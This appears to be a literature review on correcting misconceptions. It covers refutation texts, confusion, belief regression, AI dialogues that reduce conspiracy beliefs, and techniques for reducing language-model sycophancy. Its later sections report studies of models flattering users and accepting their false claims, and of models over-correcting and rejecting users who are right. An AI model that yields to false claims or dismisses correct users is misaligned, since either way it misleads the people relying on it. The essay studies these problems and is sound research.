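Compared with the plain lecture, the effect sizes were 0.79 for refutation and 0.83 for dialogue. The plain lecture was the shortest video, so the lecture with extra facts is a fairer comparison. Compared with that lecture, the same data give effect sizes of about 0.5 for refutation and 0.6 for dialogue, still larger than the average of 0.37 for refutation texts. Students with the strongest physics backgrounds lost nothing by hearing about errors they probably didn't make.

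The researchers tested students straight after the video, so the experiment doesn't show how long the gains lasted. They also excluded 314 of the 678 students, mostly for not finishing, rushing the tests or watching more than one video. If one video led more struggling students to quit than another did, that would distort the comparison.

The dialogue worked about as well as the refutation, even though the student who disagreed with the tutor was an actor. In a related experiment, *Raising cognitive load with linear multimedia to promote conceptual change* (Muller, Sharma and Reimann, 2008) found that viewers of the dialogue judged themselves similar to the student. They also reported more mental effort than viewers of a lecture, and scored higher. A model might therefore get much of the benefit by describing how other people go wrong, which would be less embarrassing for the user.

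Cognitive conflict seems much less effective without an explanation. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, few people found the rule when a chatbot only tried to disprove their guesses.

### When confusion helps

Confusion may be part of how cognitive conflict works. Sidney D'Mello and Arthur Graesser summarise three experiments, published in 2011 and 2014, in which they and their colleagues tested this. People learned to spot flaws in research studies by talking with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. In some trials, the characters disagreed or both said something false, and the learner had to decide who was right. The characters corrected every false statement before the end.

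The contradictions helped only the people who were confused by them. These people learned substantially more than they did in trials without contradictions, and they also did better at finding flaws in quite different studies. Many were reluctant to admit confusion, but their answers to questions asked immediately after a contradiction revealed it. Developers who ask users whether a reply confused them could therefore get misleading answers.

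The researchers controlled who encountered a contradiction but not who was confused by it. People who pay close attention may be more likely both to notice a contradiction and to learn from what follows, so attention may explain some of the extra learning. D'Mello and Graesser themselves doubt that the feeling of confusion causes learning directly. They think it prompts people to stop and reason, and that the reasoning helps them learn.

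In another of their experiments, the computer told people that correct answers were wrong. Those who reported confusion spent longer on an explanatory text and learned more than people who received accurate feedback. A chat model shouldn't give false feedback like this, since a user might leave before it is corrected. It also doesn't need to, because a user with a misconception already has a real contradiction to discover.

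Confusion helps people learn only if they can resolve it. When people tried to work out why a device such as a doorbell had failed, those who partly resolved their confusion did better on a later comprehension test than those who stayed confused. D'Mello and Graesser's *Dynamics of affective states during complex learning* proposes that unresolved confusion turns into frustration and eventually boredom.

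This raises the question of how quickly a model should step in. In *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, Lehman (2014) surveyed learners, who said they wanted more information and feedback when confused. Expert human tutors mostly responded to confusion by explaining the material directly. But in her two experiments with animated characters, people learned when the help gave them a chance to stop and think. For the mother, a reasonable compromise might be to ask one question about January and then explain in the next reply, whatever she answers.

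### Learning more and feeling it less

The best-known evidence that people dislike effective teaching comes from physics classes at Harvard. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly divided the students in two courses into two groups, which took two kinds of class consecutively, in opposite orders. In one, the instructor gave a polished lecture and solved example problems. In the other, students first tried to solve the problems in small groups, and then the instructor gave the solution. The handouts, slides and solutions were identical in both, and 149 students completed the study.

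At the end of each class, students rated how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after working on the problems themselves than after a lecture, but their feeling of having learned was 0.56 standard deviations lower.

These figures compare averages, so they don't mean that the students who felt they had learned most had learned least. The gain in scores was also modest, at about one extra question out of 12, as a commenter on a blog post about the study pointed out.

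Deslauriers and colleagues think that students judged their learning by how smoothly the class went. In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 called the group-work classes disjointed, 14 mentioned frustration and confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Students who rated the instructor as effective also felt they had learned more, and once the researchers accounted for this rating, the type of class made no further difference to how much students felt they had learned. This result only weakly supports the explanation, because both ratings came from the same short survey and may reflect one general impression of the class.

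Gelman (2023), a statistician who uses active learning in his own classes, offers another explanation in the blog post *Students learn more from active classrooms, but they think they're learning less!* He finds it more plausible that struggling with problems makes students realize how much they don't know. If so, their lower ratings may be more accurate, and the lecture may have made students overconfident. He also points out that the results come from physics classes at one elite university.

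The Sydney videos fit the idea that a smooth explanation can make people overconfident. Muller and Sharma report that students' average confidence in their answers, rated on a seven-point scale, rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points after each of the four videos. Yet students who watched the plain lecture learned only about half as much as those who heard about misconceptions. The experiment didn't measure how much students liked the videos, so it can't show whether they disliked the more effective ones.

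Refutation may sometimes help people judge themselves better. De Bruin cites research in which refutation texts helped readers judge more accurately how well they had understood.

### Corrections that people don't mind

A near copy of the Harvard experiment produced the opposite result. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) studied 146 second-year students at Baylor College of Medicine. One session covered high blood pressure and the other reading heart traces. Each student attended one session as a lecture and the other as a class in which teams discussed the same cases. The survey questions were much the same as at Harvard.

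Students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after working in teams, and this time they also felt they had learned more, by 0.56 standard deviations. Scores rose by almost half a standard deviation for students in the lower half of the previous year's results, while the estimated gain for the upper half was 0.05 and could easily be due to chance.

The medical students may have felt better about it because they struggled less. Their teams had only a minute or two to answer a multiple-choice question before the instructor explained it, whereas the Harvard students worked on physics problems they didn't at first know how to solve. The medical students had also done team-based learning the year before. But the subjects, instructors and students differed too, so we can't tell from this comparison why the medical students felt better.

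Other classroom studies give mixed results. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. The study didn't randomly assign students to courses, and its title suggests that how instructors run the activities explains some of the difference. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, compared two versions of a statistics workshop. Students who took part in an experiment and analysed their own data ended with more knowledge and confidence than students who only heard about the experiment and used ready-made data. They were no more satisfied, but a study of only 39 students could have missed a difference.

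These studies concern effort more than correction. On correction itself, the meta-analysis by Danielson and colleagues found that refutation texts had no reliable effect on readers' emotions. This suggests that saying outright that a belief is wrong adds little distress on average, though there could still be a small effect, or strong reactions among a few readers. Danielson and colleagues also describe a distinction between "cold" and "hot" conceptual change. Someone can revise an idea about Newtonian physics without emotional turmoil, but changing one's mind about the climate may involve friends, loyalties and attitudes towards scientists. The mother's theory of the seasons is probably closer to the physics example.

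Whether people enjoy a surprise may depend on whether they can make sense of it. D'Mello and Graesser describe an experiment by Paul Silvia in which people read unfamiliar poems. Those who received the background needed to understand a poem found it interesting, and those who didn't found it confusing. Similarly, the January date could intrigue the mother if it comes with an explanation she can follow, but merely annoy her without one.

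### How far approval can stand in for learning

The comparisons so far allow a rough test of the claim that people like teaching less when it is more effective. The last row comes from Bo and colleagues' experiment on correcting code.

| Study | More effective method | Difference in learning or results | Difference in learners' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deslauriers and colleagues | Trying problems before seeing the solution | 0.46 SD higher | Felt learning 0.56 SD lower |
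| Boedeker and colleagues | Discussing cases in teams | 0.27 SD higher | Felt learning 0.56 SD higher |
| Muller and Sharma | Videos that raise misconceptions | About twice the gain | Same rise in confidence |
| Allen and Baughman | Taking part in the experiment | More knowledge | Satisfaction no higher |
| Bo and colleagues | Corrective chatbot | 49% of possible improvement, against 5% | No significant difference in helpfulness or enjoyment |

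The claim is too strong. A developer who chose the method that people rated higher would have chosen badly at Harvard and well at Baylor, and the ratings in the other three rows would have given little or no guidance. Five studies with different measures can't show how often each outcome occurs. But they show that a method can be much more effective without learners noticing, so approval is an unreliable substitute for testing what people learned.

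The feeling of having learned may be least reliable for the people who most need correcting. In physics classes at Harvard, it matched test scores better among students who already knew more physics, though the statistical evidence for this was only moderate. A user with a misconception is usually more like the students who knew less. She may also rate a reply partly on whether it agrees with her, as raters of training data do. The Harvard students had little reason to judge their classes that way.

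Approval still matters, because a user who finds a model tiresome may stop reading or switch to one that agrees with her. Developers may be able to reduce the irritation without giving up the correction. At the start of a later physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining why active learning can feel less effective than it is. By the end of the semester, over 65% of the students said their opinion of its effectiveness had improved, and 75% said the talk had helped. There was no comparison group, so some of them might have changed their minds without the talk. A model could do something similar in a sentence, by telling the mother that it is asking her to guess because the answer surprises most people.

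People's opinions may also become more informative with time. In *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms learn more than they think* (Reuell, 2019), Deslauriers said that overall course evaluations had gone up in all the Harvard courses his team had converted to active learning. Those students had a whole semester, with exams, to find out what they had learned, whereas a chatbot's user often rates a reply seconds after reading it. Deslauriers and colleagues advise teachers to give a test as early as possible so that students can see how much they have learned. A model could similarly ask the mother a question about the seasons before she rates its reply.

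## How long corrections last

If the mother tells a model in March that she now understands why the tilt matters, she may or may not still think so in September, when the class starts on the solar system. A change in belief is durable if, on a delayed test, people who were corrected still differ from people who were not.

In September, a researcher could test her in three ways. Asking what the model told her about distance would test whether she remembers the correction. Asking whether the Earth is nearer the Sun in summer would test whether she believes it. Asking her to choose between classroom posters, one of which shows the Earth close to the Sun in summer, would test whether she applies it to a new case.

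People can pass one of these tests and fail another. In an experiment described in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022), people read that the passengers in a minibus accident were elderly, and later that they were not. More than 40% of those who remembered the correction didn't believe it, and they relied on the first version about as often as people who had never read a correction. *Debriefing works* points out that people also often keep a memory of an event after they have come to believe it never happened. Similarly, the mother might still be able to describe the distance theory in September without believing it.

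### Trainee teachers who changed their minds for a month

The trial in *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* tested refutations of nine misconceptions about education on 64 trainee primary teachers in the Basque Country. (A popular misconception in this field is that teachers should adapt their lessons to each pupil's "learning style".) Each student read refutations of six of the misconceptions and nothing about the other three. Three of the six refutations also discredited the source of the idea. Students rated their beliefs, and their intention to use teaching methods based on them, six or seven weeks before reading, straight afterwards and 30 days later.

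Belief in the refuted ideas fell after reading, then returned to about its original level within the 30 days. It was still reliably lower than belief in the ideas the students had not read a text about, so the texts may have left a small benefit. Discrediting the source had no further effect. Straight after the reading session, the students also became less inclined to use the doubtful methods, whether or not they had read a text about the idea behind each method. The refutations therefore had no detectable effect on what the students planned to do in a classroom.

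The beliefs may have come back partly because the students encountered conflicting information, and not only because they forgot the refutation. In about a quarter of their answers, the students said that they had received information during the study that contradicted it. Colleges sometimes teach these myths, and companies sell courses based on them. The mother is less likely to meet anyone who argues for the distance theory. An earlier study of trainee teachers' ideas about projectile motion found that the benefit of refutation texts lasted two months, though the study combined the texts with physical demonstrations.

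### Using information after its retraction

The continued influence effect is people's tendency to keep reasoning from false information after it has been corrected. In the usual experiment, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, people read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event. In the best-known version, an early statement implies that carelessness caused a warehouse fire, and a later one corrects this. People then answer questions that require inferences about the fire. Many still rely on the carelessness in their answers, even when they demonstrably remember the correction and have read a warning that misinformation tends to persist.

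The size of the effect depends on the story. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that, in a new story with the same structure, far fewer people used the misinformation while acknowledging its correction. Telling people whether the misinformation began as a lie or an honest mistake worked no better than just labelling it false, which agrees with the result for the trainee teachers.

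The wording of the correction and the presence of another explanation matter much more. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* compared four kinds of correction with none at all. The figures show how much each one reduced people's average score for relying on the misinformation:

| Correction | Gave another explanation | Gave no other explanation |
|---|---|---|
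| Direct | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Vague | 2.51 | −0.04 |

In *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, a vague correction on its own worked no better than no correction, and an equivalence test confirmed this. But a vague correction that supplied another explanation worked as well as a direct one. If this holds for chat replies, a model that hedges about the mother's mistake but explains the tilt well could help her much more than one that only hints that "others argue" otherwise. The evidence comes from invented events, though, such as a fire, and readers had no earlier theory about them to defend.

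*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis of 52 samples, found that misinformation persisted more strongly when people had come up with reasons to support it. The mother does something similar when she works out how a lamp and an oval path could demonstrate the distance theory. A model that helps her with the details before correcting her may therefore make her misconception more persistent.

### Belief regression and forgetting

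Continued influence can appear minutes after a correction, but belief regression takes time. Swire-Thompson and colleagues investigated whether people regress because they forget the correction or because they remember it but find it less convincing.

The researchers asked Americans to rate 16 false and 16 true statements from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Two-thirds of the participants then read a correction of each false statement and a confirmation of each true one, while the rest read neither. The corrections averaged 57 words, about as long as a correction in a chat reply might be. Each repeated the claim, labeled it false, cited a reputable source, explained the error and showed the participant's own earlier rating. Participants rated the statements again immediately and a month later, when 612 of the 699 returned. Those who had read corrections also said whether they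 remembered being told that each statement was true or false.

The researchers measured regression with an index:

b = (d − i) / (p − i)

Here p is a person's belief before the correction, i is her belief immediately afterwards and d is her belief after the delay. If she goes from 8 to 2 and then back to 5, the index b is 3 / 6, or 0.5, so half of the correction's effect has gone. About 78% of participants had an index between 0 and 1. The average for a subset of eight false statements was 0.49.

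Students in Mason and Geller's study read about six scientific misconceptions. The refutation texts initially reduced belief in the misconceptions more than the ordinary texts did, but about the same share of the reduction was lost after two weeks. Applied to the group averages, the same formula gives a b of 0.20 for the refutation texts and 0.19 for the ordinary ones.

In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' study, forgetting accounted for most of the return of belief in corrected statements. The table takes the cases in which a participant believed a corrected statement and groups them by what the participant remembered being told about it. The last row was calculated by subtraction.

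| | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the false statement | 11.7% | 27.4% |
| and remembered hearing it was false | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| and thought she had heard it was true | 4.1% | 15.6% |
| and was unsure what she had heard | 0.6% | 5.6% |

The second row stayed about the same, which suggests that people did not gradually stop finding the corrections convincing. The third row nearly quadrupled. In 78% of the cases where people misremembered being told that a statement was true, they had correctly labelled it false a month earlier, so they had taken in the correction and then forgotten it.

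The researchers also report that memory explained 66% of the variation between people in regression, a figure adjusted upward because both measures were imprecise. The unadjusted correlation was 0.58, which corresponds to about a third of the variation.

The correlation also does not prove that forgetting causes regression. People who have forgotten the correction may guess from their current belief that the researchers told them the statement was true. That would produce a strong link between memory and belief even if something else had revived the belief. Asking about memory before belief did not change the ratings, but people could make the same inference in either order. The statements were also fairly unemotional, so people may have had little reason to resist the corrections.

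### Reminders and practice

If forgetting is the main problem, a correction that people remember better should last longer. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* by varying the format of corrections to false headlines. One format repeated the false detail, labelled as false. Another gave only the true detail, labelled as true. A third gave both details with their labels, the false one first. Participants rated the headlines before the corrections, straight afterwards, and either a week or a month later.

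The format with both details produced the best memory of having seen a correction, and the lowest belief in the false headlines after a week and after a month. The co-activation account predicts this. However, people also spent longer looking at two details than at one, which may explain some of the benefit.

When people still recognised a month later that a headline had been corrected, their belief in it remained low. When they had recognised this at first but no longer did, their belief had returned to about its original level. When they never recognised the correction, belief in some cases ended higher than it began, but only after corrections that had shown one detail without the other. On average, every format reduced belief. For the mother, these results favour a reply that states her claim and the right account side by side, and a later conversation that brings up both again.

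It's less clear whether the model should repeat her old belief to her or ask her to recall it, because recall can help or hurt memory updating (*Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory updating*). In one earlier experiment that Wahlheim and colleagues describe, showing people a false headline again helped their memory more than asking them to recall it if they had originally seen it twice, but asking them to recall it worked better if they had seen it once. A belief she has held since childhood is presumably more like the headline seen twice, though the comparison is weak.

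Practice might help most with errors people were sure about. In *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011), people answered general-knowledge science questions, rated their confidence and then saw the right answers. Half answered again immediately and half a week later. At both times, people corrected their confident errors more often than their hesitant ones. This is the hypercorrection effect, and surprise is one proposed cause. But people corrected fewer errors overall after a week, and when a correction failed, they were more likely to repeat the same error if they had been confident in it.

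A confident user may therefore be easy to correct and still return to her old answer once she forgets the new one. But *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (Fazio, 2010) found that confident errors people had corrected after feedback remained corrected a week later. In an experiment in *Memory and truth*, the advantage for confident errors was no longer significant after a slight delay, although the paper cites several earlier studies in which it lasted a week or more. The Leiden medical students had corrected fewer of their confident errors in the first place, so the advantage may depend on how hard the material is.

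Duke Today (2012) reports that the 2011 study's researchers suggest having people repeatedly retrieve the correct answer from memory. Such practice improves long-term retention in general, but their experiment didn't test whether it stops old errors from returning. A chat model could easily provide this practice. When the mother comes back to plan the next lesson, the model could ask her which month the Earth is nearest the Sun before saying anything about it. The model would need a record that it had corrected her, but commercial memory systems tend to keep the user's claim and lose the model's objection.

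### Do corrections of science misinformation work on average?

A much-cited 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín seemed to show that corrections of false claims about science don't work even at first. They concluded from 75 studies and 245 effect sizes that attempts to debunk such claims were "on average, not successful". After later fixes to the data, the average effect was d = 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this average combines measures of two different things.

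Chan and Albarracín gave misinformation persistence effects a minus sign and averaged them with correction effects, so the average can be zero even when a correction partly works. Suppose people rate their belief in a claim at 20 out of 100 on average. The rating rises to 60 after they read a false article supporting the claim, then falls to 40 after they read a correction. The correction effect is the 20-point fall, and the persistence effect is the 20 points by which belief still exceeds its starting level. The average would be zero, although the correction reversed half of the rise.

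Simmons (2025), in *[127] Meaningless Means #4* compares averaging the correction and persistence effects to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five he still wanted to lose, and wrongly concluding that the diet had no effect. When Simmons analysed the two sets of effects separately, the correction effect was 0.48 and the persistence effect was −0.39, both clearly different from zero.

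Chan and Albarracín (2025) say in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that they wanted to know whether corrections eliminate a false belief, not just whether they reduce it. On their definition, a score of zero means that the correction removed half of the misinformation's influence. They also say that combining the two kinds of effect let them keep more data, since only 28% of the experiments measured both. Each kind alone also showed signs of missing studies, while the combined set looked more balanced.

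The last argument is weak. Correction studies with small effects seemed to be missing from one side of the data, and persistence studies with small effects from the other, and combining the two can make the data look symmetrical without supplying any of the missing studies. The first argument is better, because it is reasonable to ask whether a correction completely removes a misconception. But readers who see that debunking was "not successful" are likely to conclude that it didn't help, and Chan and Albarracín themselves calculated a correction effect of 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. Hu, Lu and Yang, in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original data and code and reproduced the main results. This supports the arithmetic, which Butler and colleagues had not disputed.

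So corrections reduce belief in false claims about science but usually leave some of it in place. Relying on the exact figures would be unwise, since Simmons warns that even the separate averages combine very different studies. The figures also apply poorly to the mother, because the persistence effect is measured by comparing people's beliefs with what they thought before the experiment misinformed them, and she arrived with her misconception already formed.

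### Conversations with a model told to debunk

The most durable results so far come from AI models. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss either that theory or another topic with GPT-4 Turbo. Conspiracy theories are a good test of lasting correction because believers use them to explain events, and many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs that facts couldn't address.

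Participants first described a theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. The model summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. The researchers gave the model each person's rating and reasons and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" users against the belief. The model and participant then exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group had a conversation of the same length about a neutral topic. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

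In the first experiment, belief fell by about 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group. The researchers followed up after ten days and two months and found no significant return of belief either time. The estimated change over the two months was 0.03 points, and the data are compatible with a change of about two points either way. If the 14% who didn't complete the follow-up had all gone back to their original beliefs, the conversation would still have lowered belief by 12.7 points. A second experiment, with a slightly different procedure, found a smaller immediate effect of 12.3 points.

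Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, only 27.4% of those who discussed it ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who rated the theory as most important to their worldview, and larger among those who trusted AI.

These changes lasted, while half the effect of Swire-Thompson and colleagues' corrections disappeared within a month. The conversations were longer and answered each person's own reasons, which may have given people more to remember. But the conversations also produced a smaller change. The written corrections left people believing only 11.7% of the false statements, so there was much more room for belief to return. We can't separate these explanations by comparing different beliefs in different people. The trial also doesn't show that the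 effect of a conversation lasts longer than that of a good text on the same theory, because the control group discussed an unrelated topic.

#### Which part of the conversation matters

*Just the facts* reports an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation, this time with GPT-4. Belief still fell when the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate it, when the model was concise, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the model tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. With roughly 160 people per version, the experiment could have missed modest differences among the other versions, but persuasive style alone seems unlikely to explain the results.

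This fits the warehouse fire experiments, in which a vague correction with nothing to replace the false information did no good. It also suggests that a model doesn't need to be forceful. A short reply that gives the mother the January date and explains the tilt includes what seems to matter.

#### Later trials

Researchers have since tried similar conversations on other beliefs and with other models. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment run in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when some Democrats thought the attack was faked and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. *Tailored Dialogues with Large Language Models to Counter Health Misconceptions* (Zhang,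 Cheung and Cheng) used Gemini 2.5 Flash with people aged 18 to 40 in Britain and the United States.

| Trial | People | Immediate effect | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabb and colleagues | 1,224 | 13.1 points lower than after an unrelated chat | 35–44 days |
| *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold* | 789 | d = 0.38 | Two months, on a new event |
| Zhang and colleagues | 292 | 47% less agreement with the misconception | None reported |

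Rabb and colleagues included a second comparison group that was told only that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory. The full conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this statement did, so the statement accounted for about 4 of the 13 points and the evidence for about 9. The result also makes it unlikely that people were only giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since the statement alone made that answer equally obvious.

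Of the 1,224 participants, 896 came back about five weeks later, and the researchers estimate that 49% of the original effect remained. In the group that had discussed its theories, average belief went from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 after it and 70.3 at the follow-up, so about 80% of the fall remained. Much of the decline in the effect came from the control group, where belief also drifted down. The researchers had selected people for high ratings, and some of those ratings would have been lower on another day. The 49% is the better measure of what the conversation achieved, because part of the lasting fall would have happened without it. Attitudes also improved among people who had begun with an unfavourable view of Jews, but a direct comparison of the groups at the follow-up found no significant difference in attitudes.

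The trial on the Trump shooting comes closest to testing whether people apply a correction to a new case. Two months after the conversations, there was a second attempt on Trump's life. People who had talked to the model about the first attempt were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the second, though the absolute difference could be large or small. Nobody had corrected them about the new event, so memory of particular facts can't be the whole explanation. An analysis of the model's language suggests that it worked by encouraging critical thinking and caution as well as by rebutting claims. This differs somewhat from the emphasis on evidence in *Just the facts*, perhaps because few facts were available in the first days after the shooting.

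Zhang and colleagues' trial covers the kind of false belief that people often bring to a chat model. Participants' confidence in the misconceptions fell by 37%, and their agreement with them also fell. These changes may not have lasted, because written corrections also had strong immediate effects that didn't always last.

### An ordinary chatbot in an ordinary conversation

These trials show what models can do when set up to correct a belief. The researchers told the model which belief was false, how strongly the person held it and why, and instructed it to change the person's mind. An ordinary chat model gets neither this information nor this instruction, and may only hint at the error or not mention it.

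The participants had also agreed to spend several minutes discussing the belief. Rabb and colleagues call engagement a central challenge, because a chatbot can't correct people who don't want to talk to it. The mother is willing to talk, but about a lamp and thirty children. If the model starts a three-round discussion of orbits, she can ignore it or close the window, whereas a participant who did that would have left the study unfinished.

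The persuasion also doesn't depend on the truth, since developers could instruct a model to argue for false beliefs. The model in these trials argued against them because researchers had decided in advance that it should. An ordinary model has no such instruction to keep it from agreeing with the mother when she types "I think it's June".

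## Ways of making models yield less

To stop a model from agreeing with users like the mother, researchers have changed what it reads, how its reply begins, how much it reasons and how developers train it. They usually judge success by a yielding rate, the share of users' false claims that the model accepts. A model can lower this rate by telling good suggestions from bad ones, but it can also do so by ignoring users altogether.

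Suppose three models each answer 200 questions and get 100 right. For each model, the user then suggests a wrong answer to every question it got right and the right answer to every question it got wrong.

| Model | Accepts wrong suggestions | Accepts right suggestions | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Stubborn | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
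| Discerning | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 170 of 200 |

The stubborn and discerning models both have a yielding rate of 10%, but the discerning one ends with 70 more correct answers. The stubborn model does no better overall than the agreeable one. If users were right in nine of every ten disagreements, the stubborn model would end up correct 18% of the time and the agreeable one 74%.

Over-correction means rejecting users who are right. In its extreme form, a model rejects a claim it would have accepted if the user had said nothing. Instructions against sycophancy carry this risk. Shapira and colleagues found that they made models less willing to accept reliable sources as well as users, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the newest models).

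### Turning the claim into a question

When the mother types "I think it's June", the model could rewrite this as "Is the Earth nearest the Sun in June?" before answering. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea at the UK AI Security Institute. The study used 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and ten versions of each phrased as a claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two AI graders scored each reply from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

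Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to claims scored higher, especially when the user was "convinced" of the claim or put it in the first person. The researchers then compared three remedies. Their published estimates imply that the simplest, telling the model to respond "without being sycophantic", cut the odds of a reply scoring above any given level by about 46%. The implied reduction was about 62% when the model restated the claim as a question before answering, and about 81% when one model restated the claim and a second model, which saw only the question, answered it.

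Some of this success may come from the measure itself, because a question expresses no opinion for the model to agree with. The topics were also debatable, with no correct answer. Dubois and colleagues say the effect on factual accuracy still needs testing, and they didn't test users who were right.

Rewriting could hurt such users by removing their evidence. "I'm standing at the bridge and the plaque says 1931" might become "Did the bridge open in 1931?" A model given only that question wouldn't have the evidence from the plaque, which should have settled the matter. A developer could avoid this by having the rewriter remove only the opinion and keep any evidence.

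The method also works better for plain assertions than for requests that contain a claim. "Could you suggest an activity to show that summer comes because the Earth is nearer the Sun?" is already a question, so the rewriting instruction wouldn't change it. The model would have to pull out the claim and check it separately.

### Starting the reply with "Wait a minute"

A model generates each word based on the words before it, and people who write "wait a minute" usually go on to question something. In 2026, Myra Cheng, Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky applied this pattern by making a model's reply begin with the phrase. *Pushback in a Haystack* tested the method on 500 requests per model in each of five languages, using both the English phrase and a translation.

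Both versions could increase pushback. In English, some models pushed back as often as when the user asked whether the statement was true. The replies also contained less praise and confirmation, though some remained. This is more promising for the mother than rewriting her message, because the false statements were embedded in requests, as hers is. But developers would have to insert the phrase, since most chat products don't let users write the start of the model's reply.

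The researchers had noticed that the two Qwen 3.5 models, which pushed back more reliably than the others, wrote "wait" in over 95% of their reasoning. Mistral Small 4 did so in 17.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2.7%. These models differ in many other ways, so writing "wait" may not explain why the Qwen models pushed back more reliably.

Some of the increase came with more false positives, where a model objects to a true statement. This is unsurprising because the phrase prompts the model to look for a problem whether or not there is one. Even a small rise in false positives could matter if most of what users say is true. Suppose users make 950 true statements and 50 false ones. If the phrase raised pushback on false statements from 60% to 90%, it would produce 15 more corrections. If it also raised pushback on true statements from 2% to 4%, it would produce 19 more mistaken objections.

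### Asking what the model would say if the user thought the opposite

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measure sycophancy by nudging a model in both directions. They ask the same question twice, adding "It is certainly the case" one time and "It is certainly not the case" the other. The score is

S = log₁₀ [(P(yes | nudged towards yes) + τ) / (P(yes | nudged towards no) + τ)]

where τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. If a model says yes to 60% of questions when nudged towards yes and to 30% when nudged towards no, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A score of zero means the nudge made no difference on average, and a negative score means that the model moved against the user.

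The measure doesn't require correct answers or a grader, but the size of the score can mislead. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time when nudged towards "no" and 90% of the time when nudged towards "yes", the score is 0.18. Counting "no" answers instead would give 0.60 for the same behaviour, because their share goes from 10% to 40%. Extreme scores also depend partly on τ. With 500 questions, any score above about 2.7 means only that the model never gave the answer when nudged away from it. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 in one condition.

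Bhalla and Gligorić also turned the idea into a remedy. They showed models ten worked examples of a five-step procedure, and the models then applied it to new questions. For the mother's claim about June, the steps would be:

1. Note that she suggests June.
2. Work out what the answer would be if she had suggested that it wasn't June.
3. Answer from general knowledge.
4. Answer again, ignoring what she assumes.
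5. Weigh these and give a final answer.

On debate questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, the five steps brought most models' scores close to zero. With a user who sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic was less reliable, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. But models given only the instruction had to reply with a single word, so some of the five steps' advantage may have come from the chance to reason.

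Claude Haiku 4.5 over-corrected. It already tended to disagree with confident users on these questions, and the five steps lowered its score to −0.37. It was then more than twice as likely to say yes when the user was certain the answer was no as when the user was certain it was yes. This would have looked like an excellent result on a test that counted only agreement.

To check whether the procedure made a model ignore evidence, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 facts for or against a claim. Its answers still changed in response to the facts, which is encouraging. However, the researchers ran this check on only one model, and none of their three sets of questions had verifiable answers.

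### Reasoning before answering

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reasoning in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*. They gave six models, all now old, 3,096 questions with correct answers and asked them either to answer directly or to write out their reasoning first. The table shows how often a model that had answered a question correctly on its own switched to a wrong answer suggested by the user or attributed to a Stanford professor.

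| Model | User, direct answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

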